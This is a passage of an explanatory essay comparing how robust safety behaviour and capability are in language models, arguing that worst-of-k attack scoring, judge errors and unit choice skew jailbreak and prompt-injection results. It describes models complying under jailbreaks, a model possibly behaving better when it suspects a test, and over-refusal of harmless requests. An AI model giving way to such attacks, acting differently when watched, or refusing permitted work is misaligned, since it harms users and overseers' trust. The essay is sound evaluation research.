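# Comparing the robustness of safety behaviour and capability in AI models

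## The claimed difference and the unequal tests behind it

Before companies release a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they test its capability and its safety behaviour. Capability is what the model is able to do, usually measured as the share of tasks with known answers that it gets right. Safety behaviour is what the company has trained the model to do or refuse for safety reasons, such as declining to help with a weapon. Robustness is how little a measured behaviour changes under a perturbation, which is any change to the input, the setting or the model that should leave the correct behaviour the same. Some AI safety researchers hold that safety behaviour is much less robust than capability, but it is less clear whether this difference comes from the models or from the tests.

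A human example helps separate the terms. A pharmacist can work out a child's dose from the child's weight, which is a capability. She refuses to hand over morphine without a prescription, which is a safety behaviour. If she still gets the dose right when the doctor's handwriting is terrible, her arithmetic is robust to it. If she moves to a country with different prescription forms and makes more mistakes for a few weeks, the change in forms is what researchers call a distribution shift, a difference between training and test conditions that nobody chose in order to cause failure.

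A forger who keeps altering a prescription until one version gets past the pharmacist is using adversarial perturbations, changes that someone searches for because they make the target fail. The equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what it was safety-trained to refuse. In an everyday example, a chatbot user meets a refusal, rewrites the same request as fiction, and gets the answer. Someone could also attack the pharmacist's arithmetic by searching for a layout of numbers that she misreads, but few people have a reason to.

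### Where the claim comes from

The claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment is older than ChatGPT. Alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. It is broader than safety behaviour, which is the part that testers can see and score. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, gave the claim its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that would let them reshape the world. He predicted that when capabilities generalise in this way, "the alignment of the system will fail to generalize with it". He added in a follow-up post that the turn "seems likely to break a bunch of your existing alignment properties".

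*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, describes his essay as an elaboration of a point in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. It also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, a study of what safety benchmarks measure, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quote a softer version of his claim, "capabilities might generalize further than alignment techniques". They list it under "dubious intuitive arguments" because hardly anyone had checked such arguments against data.

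The argument is roughly that training corrects a model's mistakes about the world but not its values. All the training data comes from one consistent world, so almost any example teaches a model a little about arithmetic, physics or cause and effect, and a model with a slightly wrong picture keeps running into evidence against it. But many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, and the difference shows only once conditions change. On this view, training produces general skill alongside an imitation of good values that holds only under conditions like those in training.

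Soares's prediction was about future systems, so nobody can test it directly yet, but jailbreaks look like a small version that anyone can test today. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum essay, makes this case. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple and appears throughout the training data, and companies with a lot of money at stake have reinforced it for years. Models still break it when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form, even though they understand the request well enough to carry it out. On this reading, the models' capability generalises to unfamiliar requests but their refusal does not.

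In a footnote, the essay's author acknowledges that one might call this "merely an adversarial robustness failure", but rejects that description. A simpler objection is that one can't say safety failed where capability survived unless someone attacked the capability too.

### An average against a worst case

Mostly nobody has, and this is the objection to the claim. Write s(x) = 1 if a model behaves correctly on the input x, and s(x) = 0 if it doesn't. A capability test with N questions normally yields an average:

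capability score = (1/N) · Σ s(xᵢ)

Each question xᵢ appears in the one wording that its writer gave it. A safety test with an attacker yields something closer to this:

safety score = (1/N) · Σ minₐ s(a(xᵢ))

Here a(xᵢ) is the harmful request xᵢ in disguise a, and the minimum is over every disguise the attacker can try. A single disguise that works reduces the term for that request to zero.

Suppose a model fails on exactly one wording in a hundred for every sum and every harmful request. A fixed test with randomly chosen wordings would score its arithmetic at about 99 percent, while an attacker who tried all hundred wordings of each harmful request would score its refusals at 0 percent, even though the model is equally fragile in both. Real attackers stop earlier, so their results depend on how long they keep trying. VentureBeat reported that one kind of attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus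 4.6 without safeguards had a success rate of 17.8 percent on a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th.

Researchers follow the same convention when they summarise models. Ren and colleagues used attacks to score safety but not capability. They built their capability score from twelve fixed benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. They count adversarial robustness as a safety property and measured it as the share of attacks that fail, which is one minus the attack success rate (the share that reach the attacker's goal).

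### Counting the attackers

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's flagship model, gives enough detail to count the tests. It covers 23 tests of capability and, by coincidence, 23 of safety behaviour, counting only tests that OpenAI ran itself and excluding those of how well monitoring software can watch the model.

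| What the tests measure | Tests | With an attacker | Borderline | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: biology and chemistry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Capability: cybersecurity | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Capability: AI research | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Safety: handling of harmful and harmless requests | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Safety: jailbreaks and prompt injection | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety: long conversations on mental health | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
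| Safety: staying within limits, honesty about work done | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The biology tests range from questions about failed virology experiments to predictions of how a mutation changes a protein. The cybersecurity tests include two long trials in which Astra had to break into a real browser and a real operating system under expert supervision. Nobody attacks Astra itself in these trials. The AI research tests include debugging failed experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. All of these tests measure dangerous capabilities, and the card includes no ordinary exams in mathematics or general knowledge.

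Six of the safety tests clearly involve an attacker. One uses a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking programs wrote, and another uses an attacking program that adapts over several turns. Two test prompt injection, where someone gives the model instructions that conflict with those of the developer or the user, either directly or hidden in material such as a web page. The fifth uses mental health conversations with simulated users whom OpenAI calls "realistic, yet adversarial". The sixth is an automated search for new jailbreaks against the model with its safeguards switched on.

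Whether the borderline cases involve an attacker is a matter of judgement. In one, OpenAI planted a message board full of improper instructions where Astra would encounter it and "repeatedly revised" the set-up to draw out bad behaviour, which is a kind of search. In another, the biology refusal test, some of the prompts came from red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. An attacker is present in 6 of the 23 safety tests, or 11 if every borderline case counts, and in none of the capability tests. The imbalance is real but smaller than critics usually suggest, because 12 of the safety tests have no attacker even on the higher count.

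The effort was more unequal than the number of tests. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. That figure covers only the model under attack, not the attacking programs. The red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks, and Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, tried 1,810 curated prompt injections. Outside groups also ran about ten more capability tests, again with no attacker.

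Anthropic reports a similar mix of safety tests for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. They cover single harmful requests, longer conversations, malicious use of coding agents, influence operations and prompt injection. A year earlier, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reported tests of harmful requests, harmless requests, bias and child safety, as well as a test of prompt injection attacks.

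### Searches in opposite directions

In capability tests, OpenAI's testers look for the conditions in which the model does best. They try different prompts and supporting software, and they treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Repeated attempts count in the model's favour. On a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI keeps the best of four attempts and reports 99.2 percent for Astra. On a test of browser exploits, one full success in five attempts earns full marks. In the jailbreak test with an adaptive attacker, by contrast, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts.

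Refusals skew the scores further. Astra declines some of the biology questions, so OpenAI also publishes scores that count each refusal as correct. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 63.33 to 90.00 percent.

These testing methods make sense for a company worried about danger, because it wants to know the most harm the model could do and how little provocation it would take. But they are close to useless for comparing robustness. Capability tests look for the model's best performance while safety tests look for its worst behaviour, so a gap between the results would appear even if capability and safety behaviour were equally robust.

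Two of OpenAI's biology results show how much an attacker can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, responded safely to 94.3 percent of the most severe prompts in the biology refusal test, but refused only 10.3 percent of the severe biology prompts in the fixed jailbreak set. Astra's figures are 99.8 and 98.2 percent. The two sets use different prompts and slightly different scoring, and OpenAI points out that the attacking programs wrote the jailbreaks specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Still, the drop is 84 points for Sol and under 2 for Astra, which suggests that fragility under attack isn't a fixed property of safety training. For the virology questions, the card gives only the unattacked score.

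### Hard tests and attacked tests

Some capability tests are very hard by design, even without an attacker. In one protein test, OpenAI gave Astra five near-identical candidates, all of which standard prediction software rated highly, so that the obvious shortcut would fail. Astra scored 0.0 percent. But the designers did not search for wording that Astra in particular would get wrong.

Some safety tests are somewhat closer to an attack. OpenAI built its main set of harmful requests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It similarly tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, though this test doesn't fit neatly into either column of the count. Selecting for earlier failures is a weak form of search, and it lowers scores, most of all for the models that produced those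 failures.

One safety test works much like a capability benchmark. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, let Astra take the next turn in each, and had an automated monitor flag misaligned behaviour. Nobody had picked the tasks to provoke misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063 percent, at the level of actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the runs, so the true rate of such actions may be higher. Even so, anyone who compared the 0.063 percent figure with an ordinary exam score would conclude that safety behaviour is more robust than capability.

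Tests run without attacks are not enough to settle the matter, because a test with a safety label may measure capability. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, scores on MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with the capability score. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Comparing MT-Bench with a mathematics exam would therefore largely mean comparing two measures of capability.

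A fair test of whether safety behaviour fails more easily than capability would have one attacker try to make the same model give wrong answers to questions it normally gets right, and break safety rules it normally follows. The attacker would have the same time and the same freedom to change the input for both tasks. The test would then repeat the comparison with input changes that nobody chose to cause failure.

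## When two robustness scores can be compared

A robustness score depends on five choices: which items to test (such as sums or harmful requests), which perturbations to allow, who chooses among them, how many attempts each item gets, and what counts as a failure. If two tests differ in any of these, their scores can differ even when the behaviours they measure are equally fragile.

| Choice | A typical test of arithmetic under rewording | A typical test of refusals under attack |
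|---|---|---|
| Items | Sums the model normally gets right | Harmful requests the model normally refuses |
| Allowed perturbations | Rewordings with the same answer | Disguises for the same request |
| Who chooses | Chance, or the writer of the test | An attacker who wants a failure |
| Attempts per item | Usually one | From one to several hundred |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong number | An answer that a judge considers harmful |

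The choice of items includes the setting in which the model works. The attack that usually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts did so when the model was operating a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that the same kind of attack failed all 200 times when the model was writing code.

An attacker can also do some of the searching before the first attempt. The red-teaming company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks that thousands of expert red-teamers had refined, keeping those that worked on several models. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.5's results in the model's system card. A "single attempt" in this test is an attack that has already worked on other models, so it is very different from a random rewording of an arithmetic problem.

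### Averages and repeated attempts

The worst case over every possible disguise is a useful idea, but no attacker can try them all. What testers can measure is the worst result in k attempts. With s = 1 for correct behaviour and s = 0 for a failure, as before, and with a₁ to aₖ as the perturbations tried on item xᵢ, the two kinds of score are:

average score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/k) · Σⱼ s(aⱼ(xᵢ))

worst-of-k score = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ s(aⱼ(xᵢ))

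The average score gives partial credit for an item that survives most of its perturbations, while the worst-of-k score gives credit only if the item survives all of them. If each attempt on item i fails independently with probability pᵢ, the expected average score is one minus the mean of the pᵢ, regardless of k. The expected worst-of-k score is the mean of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows.

The chance that a model gets through every attempt without failing shrinks fast as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of giving in to each attempt at a harmful request, and that the attempts are independent. Over 392 attempts (a number taken from an experiment described below), the chance that it never gives in is 0.99³⁹², or about 2 percent, so the attacker succeeds about 98 percent of the time. Now take a model that is 99 percent accurate on each rewording of a maths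 problem, again with independent errors. If someone tries 392 rewordings of every problem and counts a problem as failed after one wrong answer, the model fails about 98 percent of the problems.

| Attempts per item | Items with at least one failure, at 1 percent per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

The same arithmetic applies when testers keep a model's best attempt, as OpenAI does in some capability tests. A model with a 1 percent chance per try of solving a hard problem has about a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once in 392 tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for maths problems and jailbreaks. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt gives a correct answer in the maths data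 or a harmful one in the jailbreak data.

### Comparing like with like

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) set two conditions for meaningfully comparing one attack success rate with another. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of its own probability.

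Chouldechova and colleagues explain conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If 65 percent of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40 percent on the old one are alive after three, we can't conclude that the new drug is better, because the two numbers measure survival over different periods. A larger trial wouldn't fix this. No competent medical researcher would make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak researchers do something very similar.

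The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31 percent for an older method. For each request, the older method searched for 500 steps and then got a single answer from the model. The new one drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392 answers. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being a success, at least one of 392 almost always will be, so the gap between 89 and 31 percent is poor evidence that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 versions of the prompt that the older method produced and count the request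 as a success if any of them worked.

They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 percent, except at the most random settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 climbed as the settings became more random. Most of the increase in vulnerability that Huang and colleagues had attributed to certain settings came from counting the best of many draws.

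Chouldechova's group also checked how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2, allowing about 50 attempts per request. The best method succeeded on 88 percent of requests, and most of the others on less than 60 percent. Chouldechova's group put the same requests to the model 50 times each, with no disguise, and succeeded on 83 percent. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but persistence alone seems to account for a lot of what looks like skill. Any attack on capability needs the same control. Before crediting an attacker with breaking a model's arithmetic, testers should ask the unaltered sum just as many times.

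The order of two steps in the calculation can change the result. Suppose one disguise works on half of the harmful requests and another works on the other half. Researchers get 50 percent if they calculate the success rate of each disguise and report the higher one, but 100 percent if they count a success whenever either disguise works on a request. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers that use the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

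A further problem with comparing arithmetic and refusals is that nobody knows how to match the difficulty of the items. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this problem for different kinds of harm, where a higher attack success rate for adult content than for hate speech might only mean that the adult-content questions were easier to get answers to. Arithmetic problems and harmful requests are even less alike. Among other remedies, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest drawing the items from real use, so that each rate at least describes how often users would see a failure.

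A second partial remedy is to measure each behaviour against its own starting point. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, first plainly and then in disguise, using the same judges for both. Across all models and attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, a drop in safety of 7.57 points. Testers could measure a drop in arithmetic the same way. But the 7.57-point drop is an average over eleven attacks, so it is not comparable with a worst-of-200 figure from a system card.

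### Why the attempts don't simply multiply

Using the formula above to convert a single-attempt rate into a rate for 100 attempts assumes that every item is equally vulnerable. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark show that this conversion doesn't work. The second column below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other two columns are calculated.

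| Attempts | Reported success rate | If all scenarios were equally vulnerable | If 63% of scenarios were equally vulnerable and the rest immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

More than a third of the scenarios withstood all hundred attempts, whereas almost none would have if all were equally vulnerable. A mixture of vulnerabilities fits much better. The results are almost exactly what we would see if each attempt had about a 7.5 percent chance of succeeding in 63 percent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. Other mixtures would fit too, and three numbers aren't enough to tell whether the remaining scenarios are immune or just very hard to break. But for any given average success rate per attempt, many attempts always break fewer items when the items differ in vulnerability than when they are equally vulnerable,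 so such differences would be expected to produce a shortfall like this.

The other possible explanation is that the attempts resemble one another, so that when one fails the next is likely to fail as well. The data of Schaeffer and colleagues favour differences between items, at least for attempts that don't build on one another. They looked at small language models on 128 maths problems and at well-known chatbots on 159 harmful requests. On each single item, success grew with the number of attempts just as independence predicts. Averaged over all the items, it grew much more slowly, roughly according to

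−log(average success rate) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for the model and the test. The slow growth comes from a small number of items with tiny success rates. One model, Llama 3 8B, lacked such stubborn items, since every harmful request succeeded within the allowed attempts, and its average rose much faster. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law of this kind, but treats items as differing in vulnerability too.

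Newer results show the same shortfall. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.8 of 0.5 percent on one attempt and 5.5 percent within 15, compared with about 7 percent expected under equal vulnerability. For Claude Opus 5, the rates are 0.2 and 2.0 percent, compared with an expected 15-attempt rate of about 3 percent. Fifteen attempts are too few to produce a large gap between the observed and expected rates.

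In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5, an attacking program succeeded on the first attempt in 0.3 percent of cases and within 200 attempts in 10.0 percent. If every case were equally vulnerable, we would expect 45 percent within 200 attempts. The program adapts as it goes, which should raise its success rate over many attempts. Its attempts therefore aren't independent, and each may also take far more computation than a random rewording.

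An ordinary capability score can't be converted into a worst-of-k score. Suppose two models are both 99 percent accurate on arithmetic problems, averaged over rewordings. The first always fails the same 1 percent of problems and never fails the others, while the second has a 1 percent chance of failing any problem on each attempt. If a problem counts as solved only when the model answers all of 392 rewordings correctly, the first model still scores 99 percent and the second scores about 2 percent. An exam with one wording per problem would give both the same score on average. Measuring how robust a model's arithmetic is therefore requires rewording each problem many times and recording the results separately for each problem.

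The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. With a single attempt, the rates are 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 12.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is practically a tie. With 100 attempts, they are 87.8 and 92 percent, and Gemini is the weaker of the two.

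Press comparisons often lose these details. In one table, VentureBeat labelled the 4.7 percent figure for Opus 4.5 as a coding result and set it beside 89 percent for GPT-5 from a different kind of test. Anthropic's actual coding figure for one attempt is 0.3 percent, or 0.7 percent when the model doesn't reason at length before answering. The same table lists 63.0 percent at 100 attempts just above 0 percent at 200, so a reader might think attackers do worse with more attempts. The zero comes from a separate test of computer use, and only from the version with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded in 28.6 percent of cases.

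### Marking a sum and judging a harm

An arithmetic problem has a known answer, so marking it is fairly simple, though errors still occur. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used pattern-matching to extract final answers from models' text, and they warn that small differences in format may have made some models look less accurate than they were. Someone could still check those answers by hand. Harm has no known answer to check against, so testers need a policy that defines it and a judge that applies the policy, usually another language model or a list of typical refusal phrases.

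Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage that an imperfect judge does. If α is the true attack success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes, then on average

measured rate = t · α + f · (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, which its accuracy alone doesn't show. On the first system, it catches 76 percent of successful attacks and counts 16 percent of failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 90 and 30 percent.

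They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, one attack's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its answers, independently each time. After 392 attempts per request, the judge will have recorded at least one successful attack on about 98 percent of requests, though none actually succeeded. Anthropic says the grader in one of its browser tests has "near-perfect recall" but may produce false positives, and it gives the attacker 100 attempts per scenario. It calls the resulting estimate of robustness conservative. That caution is sensible for a developer, but in a comparison with arithmetic it would exaggerate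 how fragile safety behaviour is. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

A safety score can be unreliable because the policy doesn't clearly settle which answers break it. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent for requests said to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the rules and found only one where answering would clearly break them, which Llama 3 refused. Seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Many began with "Can you", so a model that only confirmed it could help might count as having broken the rules. A maths test would be similarly useless if only one problem in ten had a definite answer.

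### Gibberish and blanket refusal

Some perturbations, particularly changes to the model itself, make the model produce gibberish. In a maths test, gibberish is a wrong answer, but safety researchers have no agreed way of counting it. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the main judge counts any answer of at least ten characters as a successful jailbreak unless it contains one of 30 refusal phrases or starts with an error message. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the judges are instructed to treat incoherent answers as safe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) excludes incoherent answers from its rates. The same gibberish could therefore make a model look less safe or safer, or have no effect on its score.

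Vishnubhotla and colleagues report a result that could easily be mistaken for evidence that safety is more fragile than capability. They fine-tuned small models (trained them further on a narrow task) and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After they fine-tuned one Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy on those questions rose from 78 to 87 percent. Llama Guard, a safety judge made by Meta, marked 49 percent of its answers to the harmful requests as unsafe, up from 27 percent before fine-tuning.

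But models trained this way had often learned to answer everything with a single letter, including harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe. It also marked as unsafe the reply "FALSE", which a model trained on true-or-false questions gave to a request for help with destroying evidence of a murder. Some of the rise may be real, but a single letter rarely gives anyone harmful help. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard's scores had counted a loss of capability as a loss of safety. They recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a reference language model, alongside the safety score.

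Another option is to filter out nonsense answers. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes an automatic check that rejects answers that are very short, repetitive or mostly punctuation. It bases its safety scores only on the answers that pass, and reports the share that do. That share matters because a model that produces nonsense 90% of the time shouldn't be scored for safety only on the other 10%. The filter wouldn't work for arithmetic, since it rejects anything under 15 characters and the correct answer to a sum is often two or three digits long. A fair comparison would need a rule for nonsense that suits both tasks, or a separate count of nonsense for each.

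A model that refuses everything scores 100 percent on every test of harmful requests, under any attack and after any number of attempts, but it would score zero on a maths test. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Three of the larger models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues say this might reflect real robustness, an error by the judge or a failure to understand the disguised request. The models may also have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse any request written in it.

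To catch this, testers have to count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. A test of malicious requests alone would have shown only the improvement. A simple correction is to pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and give credit only if the model refuses the first and answers the second. A model that refuses everything then scores zero, as it would on a maths test.

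The harmless requests need to be disguised with the same jailbreaks as the harmful ones. If a model refuses to give a soup recipe because the request uses a known jailbreak, its refusal to give a bomb recipe under the same jailbreak is little evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

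## Choosing a common unit

Suppose an attacker spends the same amount of time trying to degrade a model's maths and its refusals. Its accuracy on maths problems falls from 95 to 85 percent, and the share of harmful requests it refuses falls from 99 to 95 percent. Maths accuracy falls by more than twice as many percentage points, but wrong answers become three times as common, while harmful answers become five times as common. Both comparisons are accurate, but refusals look more robust when measured by percentage points lost, and maths looks more robust when measured by the relative increase in failures.

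With p for the score before the attack and q for the score after it, both as fractions, the main candidates for a common unit are these:

| Unit | Formula | Maths, 95% to 85% | Refusals, 99% to 95% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 100 · (p − q) | 10 | 4 | Capability |
| Share of the baseline lost | (p − q) / p | 10.5% | 4.0% | Capability |
| Multiplication of the error rate | (1 − q) / (1 − p) | 3 | 5 | Safety |
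| Change in log-odds | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) | 1.21 | 1.65 | Safety |
| Attack cost | Effort needed to reach a chosen failure rate | Needs a record of effort | Needs a record of effort | Unknown |

The first four units differ on which behaviour lost more only because they started from different scores. If both behaviours had started at 95 percent, the one that ended lower would have lost more in all four.

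### Points and shares

Points are the best unit for showing how many extra failures to expect. Over 10,000 maths problems and 10,000 harmful requests, for example, the attack adds 1,000 wrong answers and 400 harmful ones. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of how typos and other small changes to French text affect language models, reports that the heaviest changes lowered the models' accuracy by between 0.63 and 1.79 points.

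In percentage points, a fall in safe answers from 99 to 95 percent is the same size as a fall from 55 to 51, but the first makes harmful answers five times as common, while the second increases them by only about 9 percent.

The share of the baseline lost is the drop in a model's score divided by its original score. It suits comparisons between tests with very different starting scores, and researchers use it for the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) also reports losses this way. Random changes to the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.87 percent of the baseline for GPT-5-nano and 35.68 percent for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Such figures are easy to misread as percentage points, which would overstate the loss.

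A more serious problem is that the result depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. Correct maths answers fell by 10.5 percent and refusals by only 4.0 percent. But wrong maths answers rose by 200 percent, while failures to refuse rose by 400 percent.

### Errors and odds

The factor by which the error rate increases is a reasonable unit when failures are rare and each one is serious. If a company employs enough reviewers to deal with one harmful answer per hundred harmful requests, it needs five times as many if the rate rises to one in twenty. But this unit can make tiny changes look dramatic, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is a tenfold increase but adds only 0.09 percentage points.

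A change in log-odds is the same size whether researchers count successes or failures, and only its sign differs. The odds of a correct maths answer fall from 19:1 to about 5.7:1, a factor of 3.35, so the log-odds fall by 1.21, the natural logarithm of 3.35. The odds of a refusal fall from 99:1 to 19:1, a factor of 5.21, so the log-odds fall by 1.65.

A theoretical argument also supports a scale of this kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a study of image-recognition models, gives each model a "skill" and each image a difficulty. If a new test is harder by a fixed amount but has the same spread of difficulties, every model moves the same distance on a probit scale, which replaces a score with the matching position on a bell curve, even though the models lose different numbers of points. The probit and log-odds scales have similar shapes. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution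 Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the two scales were almost equally good at producing a straight line between old and new scores on one set of images (a fit of 0.998 for log-odds and 0.996 for probit, where 1 is perfect).

The choice between them still matters in the example. On the probit scale the maths loses 0.61 and the refusals 0.68, so safety's loss is 12 percent larger, compared with 36 percent larger in log-odds. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, stretches the top of the scale less:

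h = 2 · arcsin(√p) − 2 · arcsin(√q)

The effect size is 0.34 for the maths and 0.25 for the refusals, so capability again shows the larger loss. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also uses an effect size to measure changes in accuracy under harmless rewording, with a threshold for calling a difference "small". Such thresholds are helpful within a single task, but less useful for comparing maths with refusals, because nobody knows how to match the difficulty of the two.

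### Guesses, floors and ceilings

A model can get some questions right by guessing. If a blind guess succeeds with probability c, a common correction is

corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

If the maths problems offer four options each, the chance score c is 0.25 and the corrected scores are 93.3 and 80.0 percent. The share of the baseline lost rises from 10.5 to 14.3 percent, and the change in log-odds rises from 1.21 to 1.25. The error rate still triples, because the correction multiplies both error rates by the same number.

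Refusals have no obvious guessing rate, because the score of a model that ignores the content of requests depends entirely on how often it refuses. Scoring harmful and harmless requests in pairs solves this. A model that refuses at random with probability r will refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one in r · (1 − r) of the pairs. This is at most 25 percent, the expected score from random guessing on a four-option test.

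A small drop in score isn't evidence of robustness if the model started near chance. A model that scores 30 percent on a four-option test, for example, can lose only 5 points before it does no better than chance. An attacker may be able to push it below chance by steering it towards wrong options, in which case the corrected score is negative.

Error multiplication and log-odds are unreliable when starting scores are high. Neither has a finite value when p is 1, and just below that the result depends on a few items. On a test of 200 harmful requests, a fall from 99 to 95 percent is a rise from 2 failures to 10. If there had been 1 failure at the start, the error rate would have multiplied by 10 and the log-odds would have changed by 2.35. With 4 failures at the start, those figures would be 2.5 and 0.95, and capability would have lost more in both units. Adding half a success and half a failure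 to each count is a common way to avoid dividing by zero, but removing the noise requires a larger test.

Marking errors can also reverse the order. Suppose 5 percent of maths answers were marked wrong before the attack, but 3 percentage points of that came from mistakes in the answer key. The real error rate then rose from 2 to 12 percent, a factor of 6, and the log-odds changed by 1.90. In that case, capability lost more than safety in every unit computed from the scores.

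Testers can avoid these problems by giving both behaviours the same starting score. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked only the items that a model had handled correctly beforehand, because otherwise a later mistake might reflect a lack of capability rather than a lack of robustness. Both behaviours then start at 100 percent, and their order no longer depends on the unit. In the example, assuming the attack never corrects a mistake, the model fails on 10.5 percent of the selected maths problems and 4.0 percent of the selected requests. These figures equal the shares of the baseline lost, so this method amounts to choosing that unit and isn't neutral. A model that solves a problem only six times in ten may also pass the first check by luck and then fail even without an attack, so testers should require several correct answers to the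 unaltered item.

### Judging a loss against what the baseline predicts

Researchers in image recognition met the problem of unequal starting scores years earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, considered two models. One falls from 80 percent on the usual test to 75 percent on a new one, and the other falls from 90 to 76. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new test, but it has lost nearly three times as many points. To separate robustness from accuracy, they asked how well a model with a given starting score normally does on the new test. They called the difference effective robustness:

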